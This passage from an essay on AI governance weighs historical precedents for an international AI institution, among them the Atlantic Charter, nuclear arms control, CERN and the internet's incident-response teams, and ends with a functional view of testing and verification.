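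Choosing 46 months also relies on hindsight about which declaration would matter. If an AI treaty were signed in September 2027, the timing would be a coincidence unless something connected the treaty to Bletchley, such as the same governments, wording or procedures. The lack of a treaty by then would not show that Bletchley had failed.

### Precedents that other writers prefer

Most writers who use history to argue for AI institutions choose examples with a clear technical subject. In *How to Govern the Existential Risk of AI* (2026), Mary Robinson, a former president of Ireland, and Ahmet Üzümcü, who once led the international body that enforces the ban on chemical weapons, use nuclear weapons and infectious diseases to argue that governments have managed global risks before and must now do so for AI. These cases show that international control of a dangerous technology is possible, but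 they do not show that a declaration of principles is a good way to begin.

Fauchet also relies on the example of nuclear weapons, which many countries have but none has used in war since 1945. This is weaker evidence for a global agreement than he suggests, because fear of retaliation may explain much of the restraint, and he does not separate its effect from that of treaties. He is more persuasive on the practical questions of what the limits on AI would be, how to test for them and who would monitor compliance.

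Another popular model is CERN, the European laboratory for particle physics, which governments founded by treaty in the 1950s. *Artificial intelligence and the challenge for global governance* (Krasodomski, Gwagwa and colleagues, 2024) includes an essay by Elliot Jones on what a "CERN for AI" might address. CERN is a precedent more for shared research than for restricting what others build, so it fits the scientific network proposed at Bletchley better than the institution described in the Call.

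Writers on foreign policy make the case for the Atlantic Charter itself. In *Remembering the Atlantic Charter*, Patrick (2011) acknowledges that it was unsigned and imprecise but credits it with inspiring plans for the UN, the Bretton Woods institutions and an International Trade Organization. The trade organization complicates his argument, because it failed despite having the same principles and largely the same planners as the others. Governments completed a charter for it in 1948, but Congress never approved American membership and the organization never came into being.

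Britain and the United States issued a New Atlantic Charter in 2021. The Atlantic Council's *How the New Atlantic Charter can save the free world* welcomed it as a good beginning but cautioned that "declarations are not self-executing", which also fits the 1941 charter.

Some critics object to these analogies. In *A Historical Model for AI Regulation and Collaboration*, Coral considers nuclear weapons a counterproductive comparison and prefers the Human Genome Project, which directed a revolutionary technology towards public benefit. The Carnegie Endowment (2024) expects AI to need several institutions with different memberships. Some might be new, but more often governments would have to extend the powers and skills of existing ones.

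Komaitis makes the most detailed case against a central institution, drawing on the history of the internet. Separate organizations set the internet's technical standards and coordinate its addresses, and none runs the whole network. After a self-spreading program called the Morris worm disrupted much of the internet in 1988, specialists created an emergency response centre. Other response teams followed in different countries and industries without the first centre becoming a global authority, and in 1990 the teams gained a forum for sharing information. Komaitis wants AI testing institutes to develop in a similar way, with methods comparable enough for one country to use another's results.

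Komaitis's model avoids having to get every major power into one organization, but it is less convincing on how evaluators would get access to AI companies. Operators of connected networks had a strong interest in sharing information because a flaw in one network could harm the others, whereas an AI company may have commercial reasons to keep an evaluator out. Komaitis recognizes that AI is far more concentrated than the internet, and he leaves governments to set rules and accountability requirements.

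The Bennett School's *Moving Beyond Competition* (2026) challenges the idea of starting with principles. It analyses 714 policy documents from the UN, the World Trade Organization, the OECD and NATO, and recommends cooperation in specific fields, where practical achievements could build support without comprehensive agreement on principles. The Allies' separate negotiations on food, relief and money lend this approach some support, although Pasvolsky found negotiating separately cumbersome by 1943.

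Microsoft's *Global Governance*, a collection of expert studies, suggests asking which functions AI governance needs instead of which past institution it most resembles. Microsoft has an interest in the answer because it develops AI, but the question is useful. Applying it to the Call gives three tasks, which need not belong to one organization. Testing institutes could develop common standards, and the UN can already convene governments. Verification is harder to assign to an existing body because inspectors would need access to models that companies control.
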